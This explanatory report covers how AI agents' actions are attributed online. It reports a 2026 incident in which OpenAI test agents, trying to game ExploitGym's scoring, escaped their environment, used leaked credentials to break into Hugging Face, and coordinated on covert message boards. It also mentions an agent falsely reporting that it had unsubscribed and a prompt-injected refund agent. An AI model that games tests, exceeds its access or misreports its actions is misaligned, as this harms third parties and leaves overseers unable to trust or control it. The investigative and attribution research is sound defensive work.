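Communities have responded to agents in three main ways. The first is to require approval in advance, as Wikipedia does for bots. Jacobs never applied for approval, and the process suits narrower work than his agent did. Wales suggested that agents could alert editors to obscure news they might miss, a task that volunteers could define and test beforehand.

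The second response is to exclude agents. The Credentials Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for proving identity online, already banned bots from its mailing list when, in spring 2026, an agent began replying to many discussions there. The chairs needed help from W3C staff to remove it. At a meeting on 7 April, they repeated that no "nonhumans" could post and that members had to write their own messages, so that the group could attribute every message to an individual.

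One member, Joe Andrieu, had emailed the agent asking it to unsubscribe, and it replied that it had. The chairs told him that they had been forced to remove it themselves, so here too an agent's report of its own actions was wrong.

The boundaries of a ban can be unclear. The chairs noted that members who speak English as a second language use language models to help them write, but had no firm policy on how much help was acceptable. If a member's message reads as if a model wrote it, the group has to work out whether an agent sent it or a person had a model's help with the grammar.

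At the same meeting, the identity company Vouched demonstrated a proposed system for letting agents identify themselves. In the demonstration, an agent could browse a shop for a hammer but could not buy it until its user had opened a link and approved the purchase. The approval created a signed credential naming the user, the agent and the permission, and the agent signed each action with its own key. A shop can require agents to identify themselves this way, but an ordinary mailing list accepts email from any subscriber, so an agent could join this one without the credential.

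The third response is to judge an account by what it does, regardless of whether a person or an AI agent controls it. Wikipedia's bot policy already does this in part, since editors may treat very fast semi-automated editing as a bot's work even if a person is responsible. Some participants in Wikipedia's discussion thought this covered agents well enough. Others replied that an agent can easily edit at a human pace, so its speed would not identify it.

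Judging conduct is the most practical of the three for everyday moderation, because a volunteer can remove a false claim without proving who wrote it, and a maintainer can reject bad code on its merits. It also avoids punishing people for writing like a model. But it treats each account separately, so if the same operator starts five more agents, each begins with a clean record, and blocking one does not affect the others.

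Attribution also depends on somebody noticing the conduct. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents from OpenAI had made test edits in areas hidden from readers and changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation began looking only after reading about similar activity elsewhere, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*. Its technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, complained about how much effort it took to attribute the activity and asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

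## Incidents in which the agent's origin was unknown, summer 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike TomWikiAssist, which told Wikipedia's editors what it was and named its operator, these agents did not identify themselves. Hugging Face could see that some AI system had got in, but not whose it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know that its agents were responsible. After the two companies worked out whose agents they were, OpenAI still had to find out which of its tens of thousands of agents had done what.

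### Nine days to find the source

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful.

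Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The rest of the sequence comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out | Does not know that its agents are involved |
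| 16 | Announces that an AI agent of unknown origin broke in, and that it has told law enforcement | Suspects no connection |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Still does not know whose agent it was | Gets an alert about its own systems, traces it to ExploitGym and starts stopping the test |
| 20 | Confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
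| 21 | Can now name the source | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI to sort through them in hours. It used an open model on its own computers because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It correctly concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion. Despite this evidence, it could not identify the model the agents ran on, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without any. The main model was in fact a research prototype that OpenAI had never released.

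*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post on the link blog skybrian-links, quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The record starts on 9 July, two days before the date Wolf gives, presumably because it includes preparations elsewhere.

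Even a complete list of commands doesn't show which model wrote them. Network addresses were little more help, because the agents worked partly through a machine that an uninvolved customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hugging Face had blocked some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. This seems like a clear clue only in hindsight, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and a request from one of its servers would not have been unusual.

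OpenAI had the records that Hugging Face lacked, including transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but nobody at OpenAI was searching them for signs of an attack on another company. By OpenAI's account, the alert on 19 July came from later activity inside its network that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the intrusion.

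After the alert, OpenAI's staff examined files that the agents had kept in someone else's account at an outside storage service. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an internal OpenAI service that supplied the agents with software packages.

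The credentials alone were fairly weak evidence. The agents had found some of them in public, where another intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI wrote only that the match meant the two companies might be dealing with the same incident. The network name was much stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI's infrastructure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised it before OpenAI called. Both companies relied on traces the agents happened to leave, and neither had planted marked data, known as canaries, for the agents to take.

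SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's July announcement as marketing until someone corroborated it, because it also advertised the models' capabilities. Evidence that Hugging Face gathered separately does corroborate the announcement's account of the agent's origin. A company that only wanted to show off would also not have known which credentials its partner had replaced.

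OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to see what its agents were doing. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to agents on such a board but decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. An outage on 4 July led to a further investigation. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the people in charge of incident response had not understood the importance of the message board, or even known that it existed. Some employees had therefore connected the activity to particular agents, but this information did not reach the people who needed it.

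Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judged the company's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true of this incident, but it is easier to catch an attack one has already studied than a new one.

### What a shared credential does to a log

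Within OpenAI, the trouble began with a credential that many agents shared. They all used it to log in to the package service. Suppose the residents' association likewise gives three agents one login for its document:

| Time | Account | Action | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:31 | association-agent | Opened the rules | Agent 1 |
| 14:32 | association-agent | Deleted a paragraph | Agent 3 |
| 14:33 | association-agent | Opened the rules | Agent 2 |

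The document service can record only the first three columns. Every entry is accurate, but a member who wants to know which agent deleted the paragraph has to find the fourth column somewhere else. The log also doesn't show each agent's pattern of activity. If the account opens 300 documents in an hour, one agent may have opened them all, or each of the three may have opened an ordinary number.

The shared credential let OpenAI's agents write to the package service, so they built their first message board by leaving notes for each other there. This required no security flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new research work on 5 and 6 July, after the outage, which closed one route but did not give each agent its own identity. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages, and one of them remarked that the board was "unauthenticated" and that "names can be posted by anyone".

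OpenAI's technical report lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to reduce. Giving each instance an identifier, as McGuinness proposes, would have addressed that risk more directly, provided agents could not gain access without one.

On services outside OpenAI, the agents used passwords or tokens that account holders had left where others could find them. In an update to its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that its models had used this way during the incident. An investigator who relied only on the services' logs would probably have blamed the account holders.

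### Names on the message board

The agents had no reliable account names, so they made up their own. The one that started the main board in July called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task kept the first part of the name and changed the rest, reasoning that it had to distinguish itself from the first agent. Three others used the names 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. METR believes the number stood for a task they shared. Names like these helped investigators narrow their search to the runs that had that task.

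METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. It compared messages with transcripts and concluded that each name usually did. But nothing prevented an agent from using another's name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally done so and triggered an unwanted action.

The agents responded by inventing a signing scheme in which an agent posted a public key next to its name and signed its later messages with the matching private key. Nineteen agents had posted keys by the end of that day, and they signed 429 messages. As with a pseudonymous developer on GitHub, no one vouched for the link between a key and a particular agent. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

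The scheme came too late to be of much use to investigators. Less than 1% of the messages on the board up to 13 July were signed, and most of the attack had taken place by then.

### Matching messages with transcripts

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and a copy of the message board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

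To link a message to a run, the researchers looked for the point in a transcript where an agent had posted it. A match connects the name on the message to one instance and shows the model, the task and the reasoning that led to the message.

The same method can reveal whether transcripts are missing. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could identify who wrote only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much broader set, including every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The researchers would have had trouble telling how much the first selection had left out without the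 board, which recorded the same events separately.

With the broader set, METR drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, linked six to an agent but not to a specific action, and could not trace the last one. Some of the six fell in stretches that were missing from a transcript. In one such case, the agent had also lost its memory of that period and was puzzled to find messages under its own name. In others, a script that an agent had left running appears to have posted the message.

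From this, METR estimates that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%", because when 99 out of 100 messages trace to a known agent, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95%. For the second figure, the plausible range is about 86% to 97%.

These estimates also apply only to the board. OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, and METR tested them against messages posted there. Neither step would have found an agent that took part in the attack without using the board. METR also found agents communicating elsewhere, though it thinks they communicated much less there.

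The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so to put events in order METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, METR dated step 110 to 14:05. METR tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are therefore dependable where an agent saw a clock often, and much less so near the start or end of a run.

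About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Hugging Face could not have worked out this split from its own logs.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motives. In July OpenAI said the agents had been trying to get the solutions to the test. METR found that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it, and that many already believed their tasks had no solution. The commands in Hugging Face's logs would look much the same under either explanation.

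### How far to trust the reconstruction

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked the results. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR found that they had missed data and invented differences between datasets. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

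The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no specific sign that the agents had lied but says it might not have noticed if they had. A model from another developer would have been a better choice, though OpenAI would then have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

Roughly 7% of the transcripts held some falsified entries, which METR took to be small tests, though it could not exclude better-hidden ones.

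OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published text. The researchers did not examine the earlier incidents during training, what happened after 13 July, or how well OpenAI had responded. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so their work doesn't confirm the company's account of its own detection. METR says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions seem generally reliable on the main events and approximate numbers, but less so on what any single agent did or meant.

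### Outside logs, developers' logs and notification

How quickly anyone identified the source depended largely on who had access to which records.

| Event | Who recognised the problem | Records they used | Time until the affected party knew the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its security logs | 9 days from the start |
| Activity in OpenAI's own network on 19 July | OpenAI | Its monitoring tool, then its records of the test | Less than 6 hours from the alert |

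On 19 July OpenAI was both the victim and the developer, so it could go straight from the alert to its records of the test. Hugging Face recognised the intrusion into its systems sooner than OpenAI did, but needed OpenAI's records to learn where the agents had come from. Hugging Face could not have identified the model even from a perfect log, because nobody outside OpenAI could use that model.

Outside logs are still valuable to the developer as well as the victim. OpenAI could compare its own findings with them, and the agents could not alter them by tampering with OpenAI's records. The risk of tampering is also a reason for developers to keep their own logs where their agents cannot reach them.

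A developer's logs are of little use to outsiders unless the developer reads them and tells the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face, but it was reporting its own mistake, and another company might prefer to stay silent. Silence would be worst for people who had noticed nothing, because they would not know to ask. These people may have included the holders of the other accounts the agents used. In July OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services involved directly.

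Developers could also make it easier for victims to ask whether a company's agents were involved. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that credentials had been stolen but had no obvious company to approach. It learned of OpenAI's role only the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A victim in this position could send AI companies hashes of the stolen credentials. Each company could then hash the credentials in its own agents' transcripts and look for a match, so the victim would not have to reveal the credentials. On 17 July, when OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, it had the transcripts needed for such a check.

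## Tracing an action back to an agent from the evidence, 2025 to 2026

When an agent presents no identifier, investigators have to work from the traces it leaves. Researchers have used "attribution" for three problems: finding the operator, recognising the product or model, and working out which agent in a team caused a failure. Solving one rarely solves another. For example, a maintainer who learns that Claude Code wrote a patch still doesn't know which customer ran it, and knowing the customer wouldn't show which sub-agent caused a mistake in the patch.

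### Finding the operator with a planted signal

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had a record of the attack and OpenAI had the transcripts, but for days nobody connected them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that connection. Someone puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the model provider searches its logs for that content.

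Their scheme involves an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which acts for the victim.

| Party | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The agent's messages or actions, and the accounts or addresses they came from | The model provider and the customer account |
| Authority | The same, plus the canary and the time the agent read it | The model provider and the customer account |
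| Model provider | The input, output, time, session and customer account of each model call | What the agent does with the output |
| Operator | The agent's software, tools and incoming content | Which canaries the authority chose, and its request to the provider |

Suppose an agent emails members of the residents' association, posing as the treasurer and asking them to pay their fees into a new bank account. Ana reports it to the police, who do the following:

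1. An officer replies from Ana's address and asks whether to put the reference "KX-4471-QD" on the payment. The officer has just made up this code.
2. The reply goes out at 14:32, and the agent answers at 14:33. The police send the code to every participating model provider and ask about the period from 14:31 to 14:34.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs of all sessions active in those three minutes.
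4. One provider finds the code in a single session. It can warn or suspend the customer, or identify the customer to the police if the law requires it.

The police don't see other customers' sessions, and nobody has to register an agent in advance. If the agent doesn't accept replies, the authority has to predict which websites or servers it will visit, leave canaries there, and record when something reads them. A canary in the wrong place won't help find the agent, but it won't incriminate anyone either.

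The reference code is an exact-text canary, which the provider can find with an ordinary text search. When nothing altered the incoming text, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and server responses. But an agent's software often changes text before the model receives it. A voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may omit it when summarising a page.

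A meaning-based canary survives more of these changes because it consists of properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Any one property appears in many ordinary sessions, so the authority plants a secret combination. In the conversation tests, it chose five properties from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. The provider runs a small classifier over each session and reports a match if it detects enough of the five. If each property occurred independently in a tenth of ordinary conversations, about 0.9% of conversations would contain at least three of a given five.

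These are the results with five planted properties and an operator who did nothing to interfere:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The error rates in the fourth column are high for a search through many customers' logs. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active during the time window, the provider would wrongly match about 1,060 of them in the web setting and 150 in the conversation setting. Under a stricter rule, which required six of nine planted properties for a match, the provider found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched only 0.20% of the others. That is still about 20 wrong matches per 10,000 unrelated sessions,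 so someone has to compare each matched transcript with what the victim received. This would be quick in the fee scam, because only the right transcript should contain the emails to the members.

The tests were also somewhat artificial, since a small language model wrote the conversations. The hacking result is based on 28 marked runs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text may have helped the classifier.

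When operators knew the full list of possible properties and tried to defeat the search, the share of marked sessions found fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking exercises and 19.2% for conversations. In separate runs, the hacking agent solved fewer of its exercises when the operator interfered. Still, with five properties the method would miss most conversations run by a determined and well-informed scammer.

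Searching for exact text takes little computation. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. The search covers only sessions active in the time window, so a provider's total archive can be much larger without slowing it down. Chocron and colleagues did not test the method on a provider's live logs.

The scheme depends on four assumptions:

- The agent uses a model hosted by a provider. If the operator runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to ask.
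- The provider keeps its logs long enough and can link each session to an account.
- The provider cooperates and searches honestly.
- The authority can put content where the agent will read it, and knows roughly when that happens.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents were OpenAI's own, so searching only customer accounts would have found nothing. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal tests.

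A match shows that a session received the canary, but not that the session did the harm. If Ana pasted the exchange into a chatbot at 14:33 to ask for advice, her session would match too. The match is therefore a strong lead. If the transcript also contains the fraudulent emails, the provider has good grounds to suspend the account, and it can reverse the suspension if the customer's API key turns out to have been stolen. Proving who was behind the account requires billing records, login records and probably a court order. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests, and review the results before acting.

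### Recognising the kind of agent

Other researchers try to recognise agents by their habits, as Li's study of posting times on Moltbook did. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and trained a classifier to identify the agent from 41 features of the commit messages, pull requests and code. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of an agent's pull requests that it finds with the share of its answers that are right, was 97.2%. Multi-line commit messages were the best clue to Codex, and the use of conditional statements was a good clue to Claude Code.

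All of these pull requests came from agents, so the classifier only had to decide which of five agents had written each one. A maintainer usually wants to know first whether an agent wrote the code. *AgenTag* (2026) notes that nobody had established whether agents' pull requests could be told apart from people's, and adds 6,618 by people to the comparison. Both studies rely on pull requests that carry agents' markers, but a maintainer needs a classifier for those without markers. Developers may have edited the unmarked ones more heavily, so the classifier could be less accurate on them.

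Websites can observe how an agent browses, and *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses an agent's actions on a page to identify the model behind it. This behavioral fingerprint depends on both the model and the software around it, so a fingerprint collected in one product may not identify the same model in another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines actions in the browser with the timing of requests and technical details of the connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested whether such fingerprints are stable by sending each of six web agents to specially built test sites several times.

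Encryption hides the content of network messages but leaves their size and timing visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) uses these to recognise individual agent products. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that this method, AgentPrint, reached an F1 score of 86.6%. It also cites a benchmark in which classifiers recognised the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across models). In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), classifiers identified which task a team of agents was doing about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Traffic analysis could help a company find agents that its employees run without permission, but it could also let an internet provider learn what a customer's agent is working on. Much of this research treats it as a threat to privacy.

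High accuracy can be misleading when agents are rare. Suppose a wiki receives 10,000 edits a day, and a detector correctly classifies 97% of edits by agents and 97% of edits by people.

| Edits by agents | Agent edits flagged | Human edits flagged | Share of flagged edits that agents made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 150 | 97% |
| 100 | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 300 | 3% |

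The detector performs equally well in all three rows. In the second row, though, people made 9,900 of the edits, and the detector wrongly flagged 3% of those, or 297, which is three times the number of agent edits it caught. An administrator who blocked every flagged account would mostly block people.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If the administrator checked the 394 flagged edits in the second row with another 97% detector, about 94 agent edits and 9 human edits would remain, and 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But in practice, both detectors may wrongly flag the same human writer because of the same tidy prose.

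Behavioural fingerprints are therefore useful for tasks such as choosing which edits to read first, but they don't justify blocking an account on their own. A provider trying to find the customer would also get more help from a planted canary than from a fingerprint that thousands of customers' agents share.

### Which agent in a team caused the failure

An operator who has the full transcript and knows whose agents are involved can still struggle to find the one that went wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. An agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps carry the error into the final answer, so the operator has to distinguish the agent that introduced the error from those that repeated it.

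Most work on this problem starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People built the teams in 58 runs, and software assembled them in the other 126. Experts read each log and marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made it. The benchmark tests whether a language model can identify the same agent and step. The original methods gave the model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error.

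Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare these methods with their own, EMFA, which traces how an error spreads from step to step:

| Method | Teams built by people: right agent | Right step | Teams assembled by software: right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
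| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The original methods often found the right agent but did little better than chance at finding the step, and on the second group of teams they did slightly worse. Some of the trouble with finding steps was due to how researchers asked the question. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions. With those changes, and with the correct answer to the task supplied, GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the step rose from 6% to 24% for the teams built by people.

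*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for identifying the step that caused a failure. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then looks for the point where a suspicious step led to the failure. Across all 184 runs, it found the right agent in 72.3% and the exact step in 52.7%. This is a large improvement, but an engineer relying on it would still start at the wrong step nearly half the time.

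The experts' labels may also be wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the models' poor scores to benchmarks that accept only one cause. That seems partly right, although GPT-5 also missed almost half of the clear cases.

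Instead of relying on experts' opinions, *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the responsible step is known. The benchmark has 12,326 such runs. On a sample of 300, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3%. Giving the same model the whole log found it in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the older benchmark, so the choice of benchmark made far more difference than the choice of method. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the higher figures may not reflect accuracy on real incidents.

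Benchmarks can also assign blame differently. Suppose a sub-agent wrongly deletes the paragraph about cheques, and a checker agent approves the result. Under Who&When's rule, the sub-agent is at fault, because correcting its step would have prevented the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule under which the checker is at fault, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake. Which answer is more useful depends on whether an engineer wants to reduce bad deletions or improve the checks.

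Chen and colleagues also show that an operator who keeps only the agents' outputs loses much of the evidence needed to trace a failure. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. Their standard method found the right step in about 30% of cases with the complete records, but in only 17% when they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly what the agents had written.

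### Rerunning a step

An investigator can guess from a log which step caused a failure, then test the guess by changing that step and running the agents again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It made the decision one step before the payment, although the payment looks like the mistake in the log.

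Shah's method restores the exact situation before a step, lets the model choose again, and runs the task to the end. The model's choice may vary, so he repeats this many times and counts the bad outcomes. Suppose the association's agent handles its document in four steps, and someone reruns it 100 times from each step. The numbers are invented.

| Rerun from | Runs in which the paragraph disappears |
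|---|---|
| 1. The main agent reads the rules | 20 |
| 2. The main agent tells a sub-agent to remove anything about named people | 20 |
| 3. The sub-agent deletes the paragraph | 100 |
| 4. The main agent reports that the work is finished | 100 |

Rerunning from step 1 usually prevents the deletion, but only because the main agent also chooses again at step 2. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome, which here is step 2. The document service would correctly record the deletion as the sub-agent's edit, but the main agent's instruction caused it.

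Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose that on a rerun the sub-agent wrongly deletes the paragraph 30% of the time and, independently, the checker misses a deletion 30% of the time. Both go wrong in 9% of runs. Forcing the sub-agent to make its mistake raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30%, or by 21 points. If the checker is already forced to make its mistake, forcing the sub-agent's as well raises the chance from 30% to 100%, or by 70 points. The sub-agent's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points, and by symmetry the checker's share is the same. The two shares add up to the whole increase from 9% to 100%. This way of dividing credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. Shah tried it on an artificial case with the same total and got 44 and 45 points, close to the right answer.

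Tests on real agent systems have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues edited the suspected step, usually an instruction or a plan, and reran the system from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of their suspicions and left the rest undecided. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 failures. It used reruns only to check steps it already suspected, so it could easily miss a cause that had not looked suspicious in the log.

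Some methods described as "counterfactual" don't rerun anything. In EMFA's final stage, a language model judges from the log whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. This takes fewer resources than a rerun, but it doesn't test the correction.

A real rerun requires the run's saved state and access to the same model, which an outside victim won't have. It also can't safely repeat a real payment or email, so Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools. And if editing an instruction fixes a failed run, other changes might have fixed it too. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure.

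An engineer can treat a model's reading of the log as a lead to investigate. A step that reliably changes the outcome over many reruns is much better evidence, and is enough to justify taking one agent out of service or rewriting its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out faults in the test and the computing environment, and keeping a model's proposed explanation separate from the explanation a person signs. A rerun comes closest to proving what caused a failure, but the association's members would still have to decide whether the secretary should have checked the document before accepting it.

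## Standards for audit records of agent actions, 2026

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if everyone involved in an agent's work kept matching records from the start. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, describes which records people, agents and online services should keep and how an auditor could later combine them.

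### What ordinary logs leave out

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Suppose the user is Ana, and that the companies keep ordinary logs:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | 10:00:02 | Request sent to agency |
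| Booking agency | 10:00:04 | Request sent to airline |
| Airline | 10:00:09 | Booking created, business class |
| Ana's bank | 10:00:11 | €840 paid to agency |

All four entries are accurate, but none contains what Ana asked for. Only the times connect the airline's entry to her agent's, and a busy airline makes many bookings in the same few seconds. Ana can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

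The W3C standard Trace Context attaches an identifier to a request so that engineers can follow it through several systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider it a possible starting point for recording agent actions, but it would have to be extended to cover who is acting, for whom, and with what permission. Permissions can also change during a task, for example when an agent asks its user to approve a higher price, so a record of the agent's initial permissions may be out of date by the end.

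### Four types of record

In the proposed architecture, each party records its own behaviour, and no central observer has to watch them all.

| Record | What it contains | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals, including messages between agents | The user's software, or the agents in the conversation |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and within what limits | The agent that passes the authority on |
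| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent, while the service keeps its own record of the same call |
| Authorisation transition | A permission before and after a change, and what triggered the change | Any of the parties |

A shared "audit context" links the records. It includes a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole task, a parent identifier that points to the event that led to the current one, and the names of the party acting and the party it acts for. The context travels with each request, either in an HTTP header or inside the access token. Tokens that name an actor already let a service see who is behind a single request. The audit context also lets someone find the records that other companies made of the same task.

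### Finding the agent that went wrong

The records below are invented. Their field names come from the draft's calendar examples, which Kühlewind and Birkholz call placeholders, except for the added cabin and price fields.

| Record | Parent | Made by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | None | Ana's app | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 3 June" |
| del-002 | int-001 | Ana's agent | Asks the agency's agent for an economy seat at up to €200 |
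| del-003 | del-002 | The agency's agent | Asks the airline's agent for a seat |
| act-004 | del-003 | The airline's booking system | Books a business-class seat for €840, with no right to cancel |

In full, the delegation record from Ana's agent might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-002",
  "trace_id": "trip-58",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-14T10:00:02Z",
  "type": "delegation",
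  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "ana-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": {
    "cabin": "economy",
    "max_price_eur": 200,
    "expires_at": "2026-05-14T10:30:00Z"
  }
}
```

And this is the one from the agency's agent:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-003",
  "trace_id": "trip-58",
  "parent_id": "del-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-14T10:00:04Z",
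  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
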